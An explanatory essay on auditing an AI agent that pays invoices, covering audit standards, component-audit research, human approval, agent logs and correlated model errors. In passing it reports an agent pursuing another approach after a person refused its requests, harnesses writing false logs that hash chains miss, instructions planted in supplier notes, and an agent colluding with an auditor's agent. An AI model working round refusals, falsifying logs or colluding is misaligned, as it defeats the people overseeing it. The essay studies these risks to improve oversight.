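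If the AICPA approves the draft criteria, they will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, although service auditors may adopt them earlier. Under the existing criteria, a vendor's controls need not address every point of focus as long as they materially meet the criteria themselves, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. If the new version works the same way, a vendor could get a clean report even if nobody had tested its agent with a malicious invoice.

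## Combining separate audits of an agent's parts

The invoice company could have a good report on every part of its agent: a SOC report on the vendor's software, a testing firm's report on the model, an internal audit of the agent's permissions, and a consultant's review of the supplier records. Concluding from these that the agent works would require combining them. Auditors have long had rules for combining other people's work, and researchers have studied how well this goes, but the research covers parts of companies, such as foreign subsidiaries, and not parts of an agent.

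### Work by internal auditors

Internal auditors check a company's operations and controls on behalf of its board. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, external auditors may use internal auditors' work to reduce their own testing of controls. They may also use the work of other company staff and of third parties who work under the direction of management or the audit committee.

How far the external auditors may use other people's tests of the agent depends on the testers' competence and objectivity. Competence means having the knowledge to do the task well, and objectivity means being able to do it impartially and honestly. Neither can make up for a lack of the other. If the payables manager who chose the agent also tests it on 300 invoices, the auditors shouldn't use the results, because the manager wants the project to succeed. An internal auditor who reports to the board is more objective but may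 never have tested a language model.

External auditors also have to do more of the work themselves as the risk associated with a control rises. They could probably accept the internal auditors' finding that former employees lose their log-ins promptly. But for an agent that releases $480 million of payments, they should draw their own sample, however good the internal auditors are.

A separate standard, AS 2605, covers internal auditors in more detail. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), complained about it to the PCAOB in August. *IIA Comments in Response to the Request for Public Comment* (2026) describes AS 2605 as "not fit for purpose in an AI environment" and substantially unchanged since 2003. The standard has no framework for judging evidence that internal auditors produce using technology. If internal auditors used an AI tool to check 50,000 of the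 agent's payments, the external auditors would have to decide for themselves how far to rely on the result. They could recheck a sample by hand, including payments that the tool had passed.

The IIA has an interest here, since it wants the PCAOB to use the IIA's standards as the benchmark and to count its certification as a sign of competence. But the complaint about the age of the PCAOB's standard is fair, as the IAASB revised the international equivalent in 2013. The IIA also accepts that "reliance is not delegation", so the external auditors stay responsible for their whole opinion.

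### Work by other audit firms

When a company has large subsidiaries abroad, the firm that signs the audit opinion (the lead auditor) usually needs local firms (component auditors) to audit some of them.

Under an older standard, *AS 1205*, a lead auditor could take responsibility for another firm's audit of a subsidiary without supervising that firm in detail. The lead auditor had to ask about the other firm's reputation and independence, and coordinate the work. The PCAOB found that working with outside firms could lead to misunderstandings about what they were supposed to do and when, so it replaced AS 1205 with stricter rules for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Planning and Supervision of Audits* (2022) describes these rules.

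*AS 2101* covers planning. The partner in charge first decides whether the lead auditor is doing enough of the audit to sign the report on all of it, given the importance and risk of its own share and how closely it supervises the rest. The lead auditor must also find out how well the component auditor knows the independence rules, get written confirmation that the component auditor's staff have the necessary skills, and make sure that it will have access to their workpapers.

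Under *AS 1201*, which covers supervision, the lead auditor tells the component auditor in writing what to examine, which risks the lead auditor has identified, and how much error is tolerable in that part of the accounts. The component auditor sends back a description of its planned tests, and the lead auditor changes them if necessary. Afterwards, the component auditor confirms in writing that it followed the instructions or explains where it didn't. The lead auditor then reviews the documentation and decides whether the audit needs more evidence. The international standard on group audits, ISA 600 (Revised), also makes the group's auditor responsible for directing and supervising component auditors.

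A lead auditor occasionally divides responsibility with another firm and says so in its report. It doesn't supervise that firm, but *AS 1206* still requires it to determine that auditors properly tested how the company combined the accounts. It ordinarily can't be the lead auditor if the firms it divides responsibility with audit more than half of the company's assets or revenues. So in a group audit, someone is always responsible for checking how the parts fit together.

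### What happens when component auditors do more of the work

Since 2017, US audit firms have had to disclose which other firms, known as component auditors, took part in an audit and roughly what share of the hours they worked. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash used these disclosures to study 3,675 US public companies in a March 2019 draft of *The use and characteristics of component auditors*. Of these companies, 37.6% (1,381) had at least one foreign component auditor, and in their audits an average of 3.7 component auditors worked 18.3% of the hours. The share was much larger for some companies, such as the seed company Monsanto, where Deloitte's St. Louis office used five component auditors who did between 20% and 45% of the work.

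Burke and colleagues measured audit quality mainly by restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. About 5.6% of the companies had one. Neither the use of component auditors nor the number of them made a significant difference to the likelihood of a restatement, but their share of the audit hours did. Among audits that used component auditors, increasing that share from 2.5% (the 25th percentile) to 30% (the 75th) raised the likelihood by 54%. If the starting rate were 5.6%, it would rise to about 8.6%.

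They then tested which component auditors' work was linked to restatements, using the 881 audits in which at least one component auditor did 5% or more of the work, because the disclosures name only those firms. Restatements were more likely when more of the work went to firms with few licensed accountants or without other experience in the client's industry. The same was true of firms many time zones away and, less clearly, of firms in countries where fewer people speak English. For the other component auditors, the link to restatements was not significantly different from that for the lead firm. A direct comparison between the two groups of component auditors would be stronger evidence that they differ, because one result can be significant and the other not significant even when the two are close.

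The draft also found that competent firms in the difficult countries generally did not have more restatements, and concluded that competence can overcome coordination problems. The abstract of the published version, *The Use and Characteristics of Foreign Component Auditors in U.S. Multinational Audits* (2020), doesn't mention this conclusion, so it deserves less weight. The abstract still reports the main pattern, but uses "misstatement" instead of "restatement" and adds cultural distance and a weak rule of law to the list of barriers. Burke and colleagues describe the results as initial evidence.

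Downey and Bedard's *Does Information on Audit Participants Explain Audit Quality of U.S. Multinational Corporations?* is less reassuring about merely using foreign auditors. It uses PCAOB data from before the disclosure rule, on multinationals whose auditors belonged to global networks. Audits with foreign participants were of lower quality on several measures, although the auditors spent more hours on them. The extra hours make it unlikely that the lower quality was due to a lack of effort by the foreign auditors. The findings of the two studies may differ because they cover different years and different groups of companies.

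Restatements are an indirect measure, but inspectors can look at the component auditors' files directly. In *The Role of Engagement Characteristics in Internal Quality Reviews and PCAOB Inspections*, Downey, Boland and Bedard compared the findings of audit firms' own reviewers with those of PCAOB inspectors. The firms' reviewers were more likely to find deficiencies when the work was less profitable and the firm had fewer professionals, which suggests a lack of resources. PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find them when the work was more profitable and the firm had served the client for longer, which suggests commercial pressure. Inspection findings therefore depend partly on who does the inspecting, even when inspectors examine the same kind of work directly.

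### Difficult companies get more component auditors

Large, complicated companies with many foreign subsidiaries need more component auditors and also have more opportunities to get their accounts wrong. In the 2019 draft, a model based on such characteristics correctly classified 84% of companies by whether they used a component auditor. A large share of hours worked by component auditors might therefore be a sign of a company that is hard to audit rather than the cause of a poor audit.

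Burke and colleagues tried to separate the two by matching 376 audits with a high share of component hours to 376 that had a low share but were otherwise similar on measured characteristics. The association with restatements remained, but the evidence for it was weaker (p < 0.10). Matching can't remove unmeasured differences, such as weak management at a foreign subsidiary.

Another possibility is that managers in some countries manipulate their results more. Burke and colleagues reply that less competent auditors had worse outcomes than competent ones even within the difficult countries. They add that competent firms tended to work for more complex clients, which should have made those firms look worse. The reply is reasonable, but better-run subsidiaries may also attract better auditors.

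Another drawback of restatements is that they include only the errors somebody found. The financial years in the sample ended between April 2017 and March 2018, so by March 2019 there had been little time to find some of the errors.

Inspections have their own selection problem, because inspectors tend to choose files they expect to be bad. Downey and colleagues first estimated which files the inspectors would choose, then adjusted the results for that choice. This adjustment makes their findings more credible, but it depends on having modelled the inspectors' choices correctly.

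Together, the studies support some caution about audits in which distant or inexperienced firms do much of the work. They don't show how many restatements a company would avoid by giving that work back to the lead auditor.

### Four good reports and a bad agent

Now suppose the four assessors of the invoice agent do competent, honest work and find no faults:

| Part | Who assessed it | What they confirmed |
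|---|---|---|
| Model | A testing firm, for the model company | If a tool reports a problem, the model tries again |
| Payment tool | The vendor's service auditor | It sends one payment per request, and reports "not confirmed" if the bank takes longer than 30 seconds |
| Permissions | The company's internal auditors | The agent can pay only approved suppliers |
| Supplier data | A consultant | Names and bank details are correct |

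One busy afternoon, the bank takes 40 seconds to answer. The tool reports that the payment is not confirmed, the model tries again, and the tool sends a second payment. The agent has permission to pay this supplier, and the bank details are correct, so the supplier gets the money twice. The matching program doesn't stop the second payment because the payments system marks an invoice as paid only when the confirmation arrives.

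If this happens to 0.5% of payments, the company pays 2,000 invoices twice in a year, at a cost of $2.4 million before any refunds. None of the four reports is wrong. Trying again is sensible when a payment has really failed, and "not confirmed" accurately describes the information available to the tool. But the model's testers took any problem report to mean failure, while the tool's designers expected whoever read the message to check with the bank first, as a clerk probably would have.

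Software engineers know that features can be safe on their own but conflict when combined. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that complex systems often fail this way, and that agents make such failures harder to predict because one tool's output can influence which tool the model uses next. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that the safety of a system of agents can't follow from the safety of each agent in it.

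*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examined "skills", add-ons that members of the public write for agents. A scanner flagged pairs of individually safe skills that might be dangerous together, and people then checked a sample of the results with help from language models. Only 18.2% of the flagged combinations turned out to be real risks, but that still implied about 14,000 in a single registry, all of which scanning one skill at a time would have missed.

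An auditor using such a scanner would therefore have to sort through about four false alarms for each real problem. A dangerous combination also doesn't always lead to harm. When the researchers kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills, the model complied most often with no skills installed. Whether the agent did what its skills made possible still depended on the model.

The model's behaviour can change with its surroundings too. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety test for agents, treats safety as a property of a model working in a particular environment through a particular harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. If the testing firm's harness returned "not confirmed" only when no money had moved, the firm's result was correct for that harness but misleading for the invoice company's.

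### How often anyone audits the whole system

Aircraft makers have to undergo audits of how components work together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for equivalent audits in AI. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that made system integration central to an audit. About two-thirds of the 58 (65.5%) proposed an audit approach, and the remaining 20 or so applied an existing one.

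The review distinguishes three places where parts connect. At the invoice company, the model connects to the data it reads, and the agent connects to its surroundings, such as the staff who review its work. The agent could also connect to another AI system, for instance if a supplier used its own agent to send invoices. Davis and colleagues found the least evidence of auditors dealing with problems between AI systems. The audits usually assessed the model and its use separately, and the model's provider rarely worked with the company using it to trace a problem from one to the other.

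Even among the 58 documents, few examined whether the parts fit together. About 10% assessed compatibility, such as whether components ran matching software versions. About 9% assessed completeness, such as whether all necessary data reached the model, and 7% assessed who had authority to oversee decisions. Some audits measured only the model and presented the result as the performance of the whole system.

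In aerospace, these audits have independent external auditors, follow a recognised standard, and test the whole system for faults that can arise only when its parts work together. Davis and colleagues selected 58 documents that examined more than the model. Most involved no independent external auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The system's own developers took part in nearly half. Only about a quarter discussed explicit involvement by vendors, although a vendor often controls the part that an auditor most needs to see. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work resembles evaluation more than auditing.

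The review drew on a November 2024 search of academic databases, so it may have missed audits inside companies as well as most recent work on agents. Only 5% of the documents, or about three, concerned finance. The review is therefore better evidence about the state of research in 2024 than about what audit firms do now.

Davis and colleagues also cite figures showing that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. The figures come from *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), which collected 791 measures from 257 papers. It found 453 measures that assessed the model, and its counts imply that about 22 assessed the full system. Fifteen of those concerned sustainability, such as total energy use, and would not help an auditor find a double payment.

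However, these are measures of ethical principles such as fairness and privacy, and a measure can count towards more than one part of a system. They reflect what researchers chose to measure, which may differ from what auditors test. More relevant here, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced. A good score for one part may well indicate something about the whole system, but nobody had shown this in these papers.

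### Why an agent is harder to add up than a group of companies

The four assessors resemble component auditors in some ways. Someone has to take responsibility for the whole audit, and that person needs to know whether each assessor was competent and objective, and what each one tested. At the invoice company, the assessors work for different organisations and may never speak to each other. This resembles the hard-to-coordinate audits in the component-auditor research, so it is reasonable to expect similar problems, although nobody has measured them.

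The comparison starts to fail when the auditors combine the results. Accounts mostly add up. If one subsidiary's profit is wrong by at most $1 million and another's by at most $2 million, the group's profit is wrong by at most $3 million plus any error in combining them, which the lead auditor checks. For an agent, the corresponding limit is

*P*(agent mishandles an invoice) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ + *q*.

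Here *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the probabilities that each part fails to do what its assessor confirmed. The last term, *q*, is the probability that the agent mishandles the invoice even though every part does what its assessor confirmed. In the double-payment example, the first four terms are zero and *q* is 0.5%. More thorough work by the four assessors would not reduce *q*.

Testing the parts separately would be inefficient even if *q* were zero. If each of the four parts passed 300 independent tests, 1,200 in all, their 1% limits would add up to 4%, and the confidence that all four hold at once could be as low as 80%, compared with 95% for each. If the assembled agent passed 300 tests on randomly chosen invoices, that would limit its overall failure rate, including *q*, to 1% with 95% confidence.

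Tests of the whole agent can also miss faults. If the bank is slow for only 0.5% of payments, a random sample of 300 invoices could include no slow payments. It would be quicker to connect the agent to a test bank that always answers after 40 seconds and count the payments. Auditors can look for other cases where one part relies on another behaving a certain way, and test what happens when it doesn't. For example, they could have a tool return an amount without its currency, or give the agent two suppliers with the same name. An agent with 12 tools has 66 pairs of tools and 220 groups of three, so auditors would have to be selective, and should probably start with the connections that can move money.

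Separate assessments are still useful because they can help find the cause when the whole agent fails. They also cover things a trial on invoices wouldn't reveal, such as whether a former employee of the vendor can still change the software.

A lead auditor can also supervise a component auditor, telling it which risks to examine and how much error to tolerate. The firm that tested the model took no instructions from the invoice company's auditors, and may have finished its work before the company bought the agent. Its results may measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, which nobody can convert into dollars of wrong payments. The firm also wasn't working under the direction of the invoice company's management or audit committee, so its report probably falls outside what AS 2201 counts as the work of others. If the model company tested its own model, its objectivity would also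 be in question. And if several assessors used the same AI model to help them, they might all miss the same faults.

Component auditors in a group audit normally work towards one set of accounts for one year, but the agent's assessors may have examined parts that never ran together. Suppose the testing firm examined the model in March, the internal auditors checked the permissions in June, and the vendor updated the payment tool in September and replaced the model in November. Every report could be accurate even though the company never used an agent with the combination of parts they describe. Someone could discover this by comparing the company's record of configurations with the dates and versions in the reports.

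No standard yet specifies how much of an agent an auditor must test before giving a conclusion about all of it. The group-audit rules suggest that whoever signs the overall conclusion should at least test how the parts work together. The company's internal auditors may be best placed to start this testing, because they have access to the payments system, the permissions and the supplier records, and can arrange a trial with the vendor. The external auditors could then repeat some of those trials and, because so much money depends on the agent, run others that the internal auditors haven't seen.

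## Access, approval and review controls designed for people

Testing the assembled agent also means testing the controls around it, most of which were in place before the agent. The invoice company still has a list of who may use the payments system, approval rules, an activity log, and a policy that nobody may both prepare and release a payment. Last year's auditors found all of these controls effective when clerks and a supervisor were processing the payments.

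Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, that conclusion depended on whether the people performing each control had the authority and competence to do it properly. Neither concept applies easily to an agent. The supervisor had authority to release payments because a director had granted it, could withdraw it, and expected the supervisor to answer for mistakes. The agent has a credential, which shows only that the payments system will accept its instructions. To establish the agent's authority, the auditors have to trace the credential back to someone entitled to delegate the task and check that the delegation covers what the agent does.

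Auditors can judge a clerk's competence partly from training and experience. An agent may do well on difficult invoices and badly on ones a trainee would find easy, so a high score on an accounting exam is weak evidence of its competence. The closest substitute for a clerk's training and experience is the agent's measured failure rate on the company's own invoices. Auditors also have to reassess the remaining staff, because a manager who could judge the clerks' work may not be able to judge the agent's.

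### Access rights

A clerk at the invoice company could look up any supplier's bank details, but only one supplier at a time. The clerk also had little reason to look and risked dismissal for misusing the details. Every quarter a manager confirmed that the clerk still needed the account, and the auditors accepted this review as a sound control. The review worked partly because of those unwritten limits on the clerk.

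The agent doesn't have those limits. It can use every permission in its account at any hour, thousands of times a day, and text in a supplier's email may influence which ones it uses. Excess access that hardly mattered for a clerk could therefore lead to a large loss.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a document agent with this problem. Its settings let it email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The paper points out that settings show what an agent could do, and that a record of its runs is needed to establish what it did. Auditors of the invoice agent need both to compare its permissions with the ones it used during the year. If it never created a new supplier, the company can probably remove its permission to do so.

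Software for finding excess permissions isn't yet a good substitute for this comparison. Zhao and colleagues ran a set of rules on 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. The rules scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while flagging every configuration scored 0.601. Scores for individual sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, so a good result on one company's agents may not carry over to another's.

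It can also be hard to tell what a permission allows. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model read the descriptions of tools that agents use and label each one by its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. The model's labels exactly matched those of human readers for 69 of 100 tools it had not seen before. Yan also used the labels to simulate banning one type of action at a time, and the bans missed 14% of the tools they should have covered. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate for ordinary ones may be lower. Still, a manager who reviews a list of tool names every quarter is unlikely to do much better.

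The auditors can check the agent's limits most directly by using its credentials to attempt a payment to an unapproved supplier in a test copy of the payments system and seeing whether the system refuses it. A prompt instruction never to pay such suppliers works only if the model follows it, so it is not an access control. The auditors should also watch what the agent does after a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then continued with another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit.

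### Approval by a person

After hearing the auditors' concerns, the company requires a manager to approve any payment above $10,000 before the agent releases it. At the next audit, the finance director says that a manager approves every such payment. When clerks prepared the payments, the auditors would have checked a sample for the manager's sign-off. They could assume that the manager had given it, and for that particular payment. With an agent, the software that requests the approval may also write the record of it.

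Zhao and colleagues offer a method for checking such statements. They call a claim about an agent auditable if someone specifies four elements before the verdict and auditors can obtain the records the claim depends on. In their example, a firm says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The table shows how they made this claim auditable and how the invoice company could do the same.

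| Element | The firm's emails | The company's payments |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | Policy P-7, version 3: before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a permission naming the recipient and the file | Payment policy, current version: a manager approves the supplier, amount and bank account before release |
| Actions and period | External emails with attachments that the agent sent in March 2026 | Payments above $10,000 that the agent released this year |
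| Records and their writers | The agent's log, the permission server's log and the mail gateway's log | The agent's log, the approval system's log and the bank's records |
| Decision rule | One email without a valid permission contradicts the claim, and support requires every email to match | One payment without a valid approval contradicts the claim, and support requires every payment to match |

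The rule allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. A claim is undecidable when a record that would settle it is missing, and the auditors then name that record.

Two of the emails show why it matters who writes the records. The agent's log cites a permission for an email labelled tx-19. The permission server recorded a user called Alvarez approving that permission at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and file. The mail gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, and its fingerprint of the attachment matches. Three separately written records agree, so this email met the policy.

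Email tx-23 went to a press address. The agent's log records a confirmation by Alvarez in the agent's chat window, but the entry cites no permission. The gateway delivered the email although the server's complete log for the period contains no permission covering it, which contradicts the firm's claim about March. Alvarez may have clicked "yes" and meant it, but the only evidence is a record that the agent's own software wrote. Even a genuine click would not show that Alvarez had approved this file for this recipient through the server, as the policy requires.

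The agent's log contains no reference to a permission for a third email, tx-31, and the firm had lost the server's log for that hour. Zhao and colleagues treat this email as undecidable, because a permission missing from the surviving records may still have existed. They would report the lost log as a separate problem.

They also prove that an agent's own log can never fully support such a claim. The log would look the same whether the agent sent only approved emails in a month or also sent an unapproved one and left it out, so no rule based only on the log could distinguish the two cases. Signing the log doesn't help, since the signature is valid either way. Auditors need at least one record, such as the gateway's, that would have shown the extra email.

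Zhao and colleagues made up the records for teaching, did not run an agent, and say they have not tested the method. The method also leaves out sampling and materiality, which are part of an ordinary audit. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective despite a few deviations, so one missing approval among 8,000 would contradict the finance director's statement without necessarily making the control ineffective. The four elements still help show how little the statement covers. If 2% of payments are above $10,000, the statement applies to 8,000 payments and leaves out the other 392,000.

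### Whether the approver looked

Even a perfect record of approval doesn't show that the manager thought about the payment. In August 2026 Yan tested how carefully people handle an agent's requests, using 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as replying to emails and booking travel. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

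| How the assistant got permission | Requests beyond the task that people saw | Requests they approved |
|---|---|---|
| It asked about every action | 238 | 96 (40.3%) |
| A model let routine actions through and the assistant asked about the rest | 308 | 142 (46.1%) |
| The user set rules in advance, with "ask me" as one option | 199 | 133 (66.8%) |

People who had to approve every action refused about 60% of the unrequested actions but only 6% of the necessary ones, so they were not approving automatically. One of the seven unrequested actions, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, may have seemed helpful. Without that call, their approval rate for unrequested actions falls to 32%. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

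Asking people less often did not make them more careful. Those who set their own rules saw about 11 approval requests instead of 18, but approved a larger share of the unrequested actions. The groups are not fully comparable, because people who had chosen "never" for a type of action saw no requests of that type, and Yan assigned all the later recruits to the group that set its own rules. Participants also could not lose real money, and a finance manager with a written payment policy might do much better. But the results give auditors no reason to assume that someone who approved an action would have noticed if anything was wrong with it.

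User reports suggest two reasons why approval fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what would happen, for instance because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Because the sample includes only reports of problems, it doesn't show how often approval works. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

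The invoice company can make approval realistic by limiting how many payments need it. A manager who approves 8,000 payments a year sees about 32 per working day. Approving all 400,000 would mean 1,600 a day, or one every 18 seconds for eight hours. Each request should show the supplier, the amount, the reason for the payment and whether the bank details have changed, because a request that says only "Approve batch 4417?" gives the manager no information on which to base a decision.

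To test whether the manager is paying attention, the auditors can have a few faulty requests mixed in with the real ones, with payment blocked on the faulty ones. A manager who approves 40% of faulty requests has less than a 5% chance of rejecting six in a row, so even a small test would usually catch someone that careless. The manager would have to reject about 60 in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that they approve fewer than 5% of faulty requests. The company could spread these over a year.

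### Activity logs

When a clerk released a payment, the payments system logged it, and the clerk couldn't edit the entry. Auditors could therefore use the log to check the clerk's account. An agent's log usually comes from the harness around the model, so it is closer to the clerk's account than to an independent record.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a log is worth as evidence. None of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. The best three keep a log that the software can only add to. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so that later changes can be detected. The researchers made one harness write false logs as it ran, leaving out a message in 14 runs and inventing one in another 14. The hash chain detected none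 of the 28 false logs, because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

Dai and colleagues also found gaps in logs that they had not altered. Of 365 such logs from five harnesses, 33 would mislead a reader. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several together, the harness rejects the message and records neither the message nor the rejection. It rejected messages for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

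Reading a log carefully is not enough to catch alterations. The researchers made one change to each of 115 logs, removing, rewriting or adding something, and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. They also tried comparing the logs with a second record, in which software outside the harness had stored every message to and from the model, every program started and every file changed.

| Who or what checked the log | Altered logs detected | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
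|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the second record (a separate set of logs) | 64 of 66 (97%) | 0 of 84 |

The people were volunteers the researchers knew, not auditors, and the agents' coding tasks lasted at most seven minutes. The models were better at identifying the fault the agent had been dealing with, and got it right in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. An audit firm that uses a model to read agents' logs could get a plausible explanation for a payment but little independent evidence to support that explanation.

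A second record works only if the people under audit can't rewrite it. Dai and colleagues assumed that whoever ran the system was honest, which auditors can't assume about a client. They partly solved this by obtaining the model vendor's stored copies of 708 calls, all of which matched the second record exactly. The bank's records cover only the invoice company's payments, so the company's auditors need other outside records for the agent's other actions. The mail gateway records each email to a supplier. For a change to a supplier's bank details, the auditors would need the payments system's own log, from a team that doesn't run the agent.

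The vendor's stored calls would be the best evidence of why the agent accepted a supplier's explanation, but they would show only what the agent and supplier wrote, not whether the explanation was true.

### Why two agents are not two people

Under segregation of duties, one person prepares a payment and someone else releases it. A thief then needs an accomplice, and an honest mistake has to get past two people. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces the idea to accounting and notes that Microsoft's guidance for companies applies it to agents, with one agent preparing financial transactions and another validating them. The paper also cites a warning that agents able to approve each other's requests can end up approving their own.

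Suppose the invoice company adds a second agent to check the first, with a separate account and different permissions. This formally restores the old control, but if both agents run on the same model and read the same invoice, whatever misleads the first is likely to mislead the second too. With two clerks, a false invoice would have got through only if each had separately been careless or dishonest.

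The cost of this can be calculated. If each agent misses a faulty invoice with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, then

*P*(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the probability for two independent agents. The correlation adds the second, which comes directly from the definition of correlation: the amount by which joint misses exceed *p*², divided by *p*(1 − *p*). A related formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent reviewers that would be worth as much as *n* correlated ones:

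*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The table assumes that the company receives 4,000 faulty invoices a year and that each agent misses 10% of them.

| Correlation | Both miss | Invoices missed | Value of two reviewers | Value of nine reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 40 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 220 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10% | 400 | 1 | 1 |

If the reviewing agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, any number of agents is at most as effective as two independent reviewers, and if the correlation is 1, a second agent finds nothing that the first one missed.

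### How similar models' mistakes are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and judged whether one followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

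Judging by this experiment, buying the second agent from another vendor would help only a little. Models from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, and those from different families averaged 0.389. If the invoice agents each missed 10% of faulty invoices, both would miss about 4.9% at the first correlation and 4.5% at the second, compared with the 1% that the company might expect from two independent checks. However, the models were not checking invoices. Kohli also compared different models within a family, so the correlation between two copies of one model could be higher.

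Other studies measure similarity by how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that across 71 models this happened about 60% of the time on multiple-choice questions where guessing would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a rate of 87% on questions about Colombian law. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. These percentages aren't values of *ρ*, so the company can't put them in the formulas, but they also suggest that models tend to make the same mistakes.

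A model's review of its own work can sometimes be useful. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), two models reviewed their own code, with opposite results, perhaps because one had already caught most of its mistakes while writing. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by another company's model raised the figure to 56.7%, but this was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify some records of the same-model reviews.

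Newer models still make many of the same mistakes as one another. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 coding projects of 20 steps each. All ten models failed about 45 of the same projects on the first attempt. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Models asked whether a finished piece of code was correct were right 53% of the time. When models were told from outside that a step had failed and had one chance to repair it, the share of completed projects rose from 51% to 59%. For the invoice company, a bank's rejection or a supplier's complaint may be more useful than a second agent's agreement.

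The company could measure the correlation between its own two agents' misses by giving both agents the same 300 faulty invoices. If each agent misses 30, including 15 that both miss, the correlation is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.44. If the misses were independent, both agents would miss about three of the same invoices.

This would still not show what a larger group of agents would miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two explanations for a correlation of 0.44 and a miss rate of 10%. Nine agents would all miss 4.64% of faults if some faults defeat every similar agent, but 0.94% if faults merely vary in difficulty. The result for two agents is the same under both explanations, so the company would have to test at least three to tell them apart.

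### Grading independence

Auditors usually treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that for agents it has three parts, and they grade each from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI has in common with the agent | Who could still falsify the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model family, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent |
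| 1 | Another team with the same reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the vendor |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the company pays | At most a cloud provider | The vendor, by inventing records before anyone else has a copy |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and it gets its data separately | Only someone who has broken the secure hardware |

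The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If the vendor won't disclose what its agent runs on, the middle grade can't be higher than 1. An outside firm that checks an agent using the agent's own model gets an overall grade of 0, however independent its staff are.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to an agent that matches invoices, with four kinds of fault. A supplier's note might contain an instruction that hides a problem, or someone might submit an invoice twice with a different payee. An operator might alter the log, or the agent and the auditor's agent might secretly coordinate. They calculate the chance that each kind of audit would find and report a fault that the agent had missed. These are the results for the fault that each audit is least likely to catch:

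| Audit | Three grades, in the order above | Overall grade | Chance of finding the hardest fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, vendor's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different AI, secure records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different AI, secure records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

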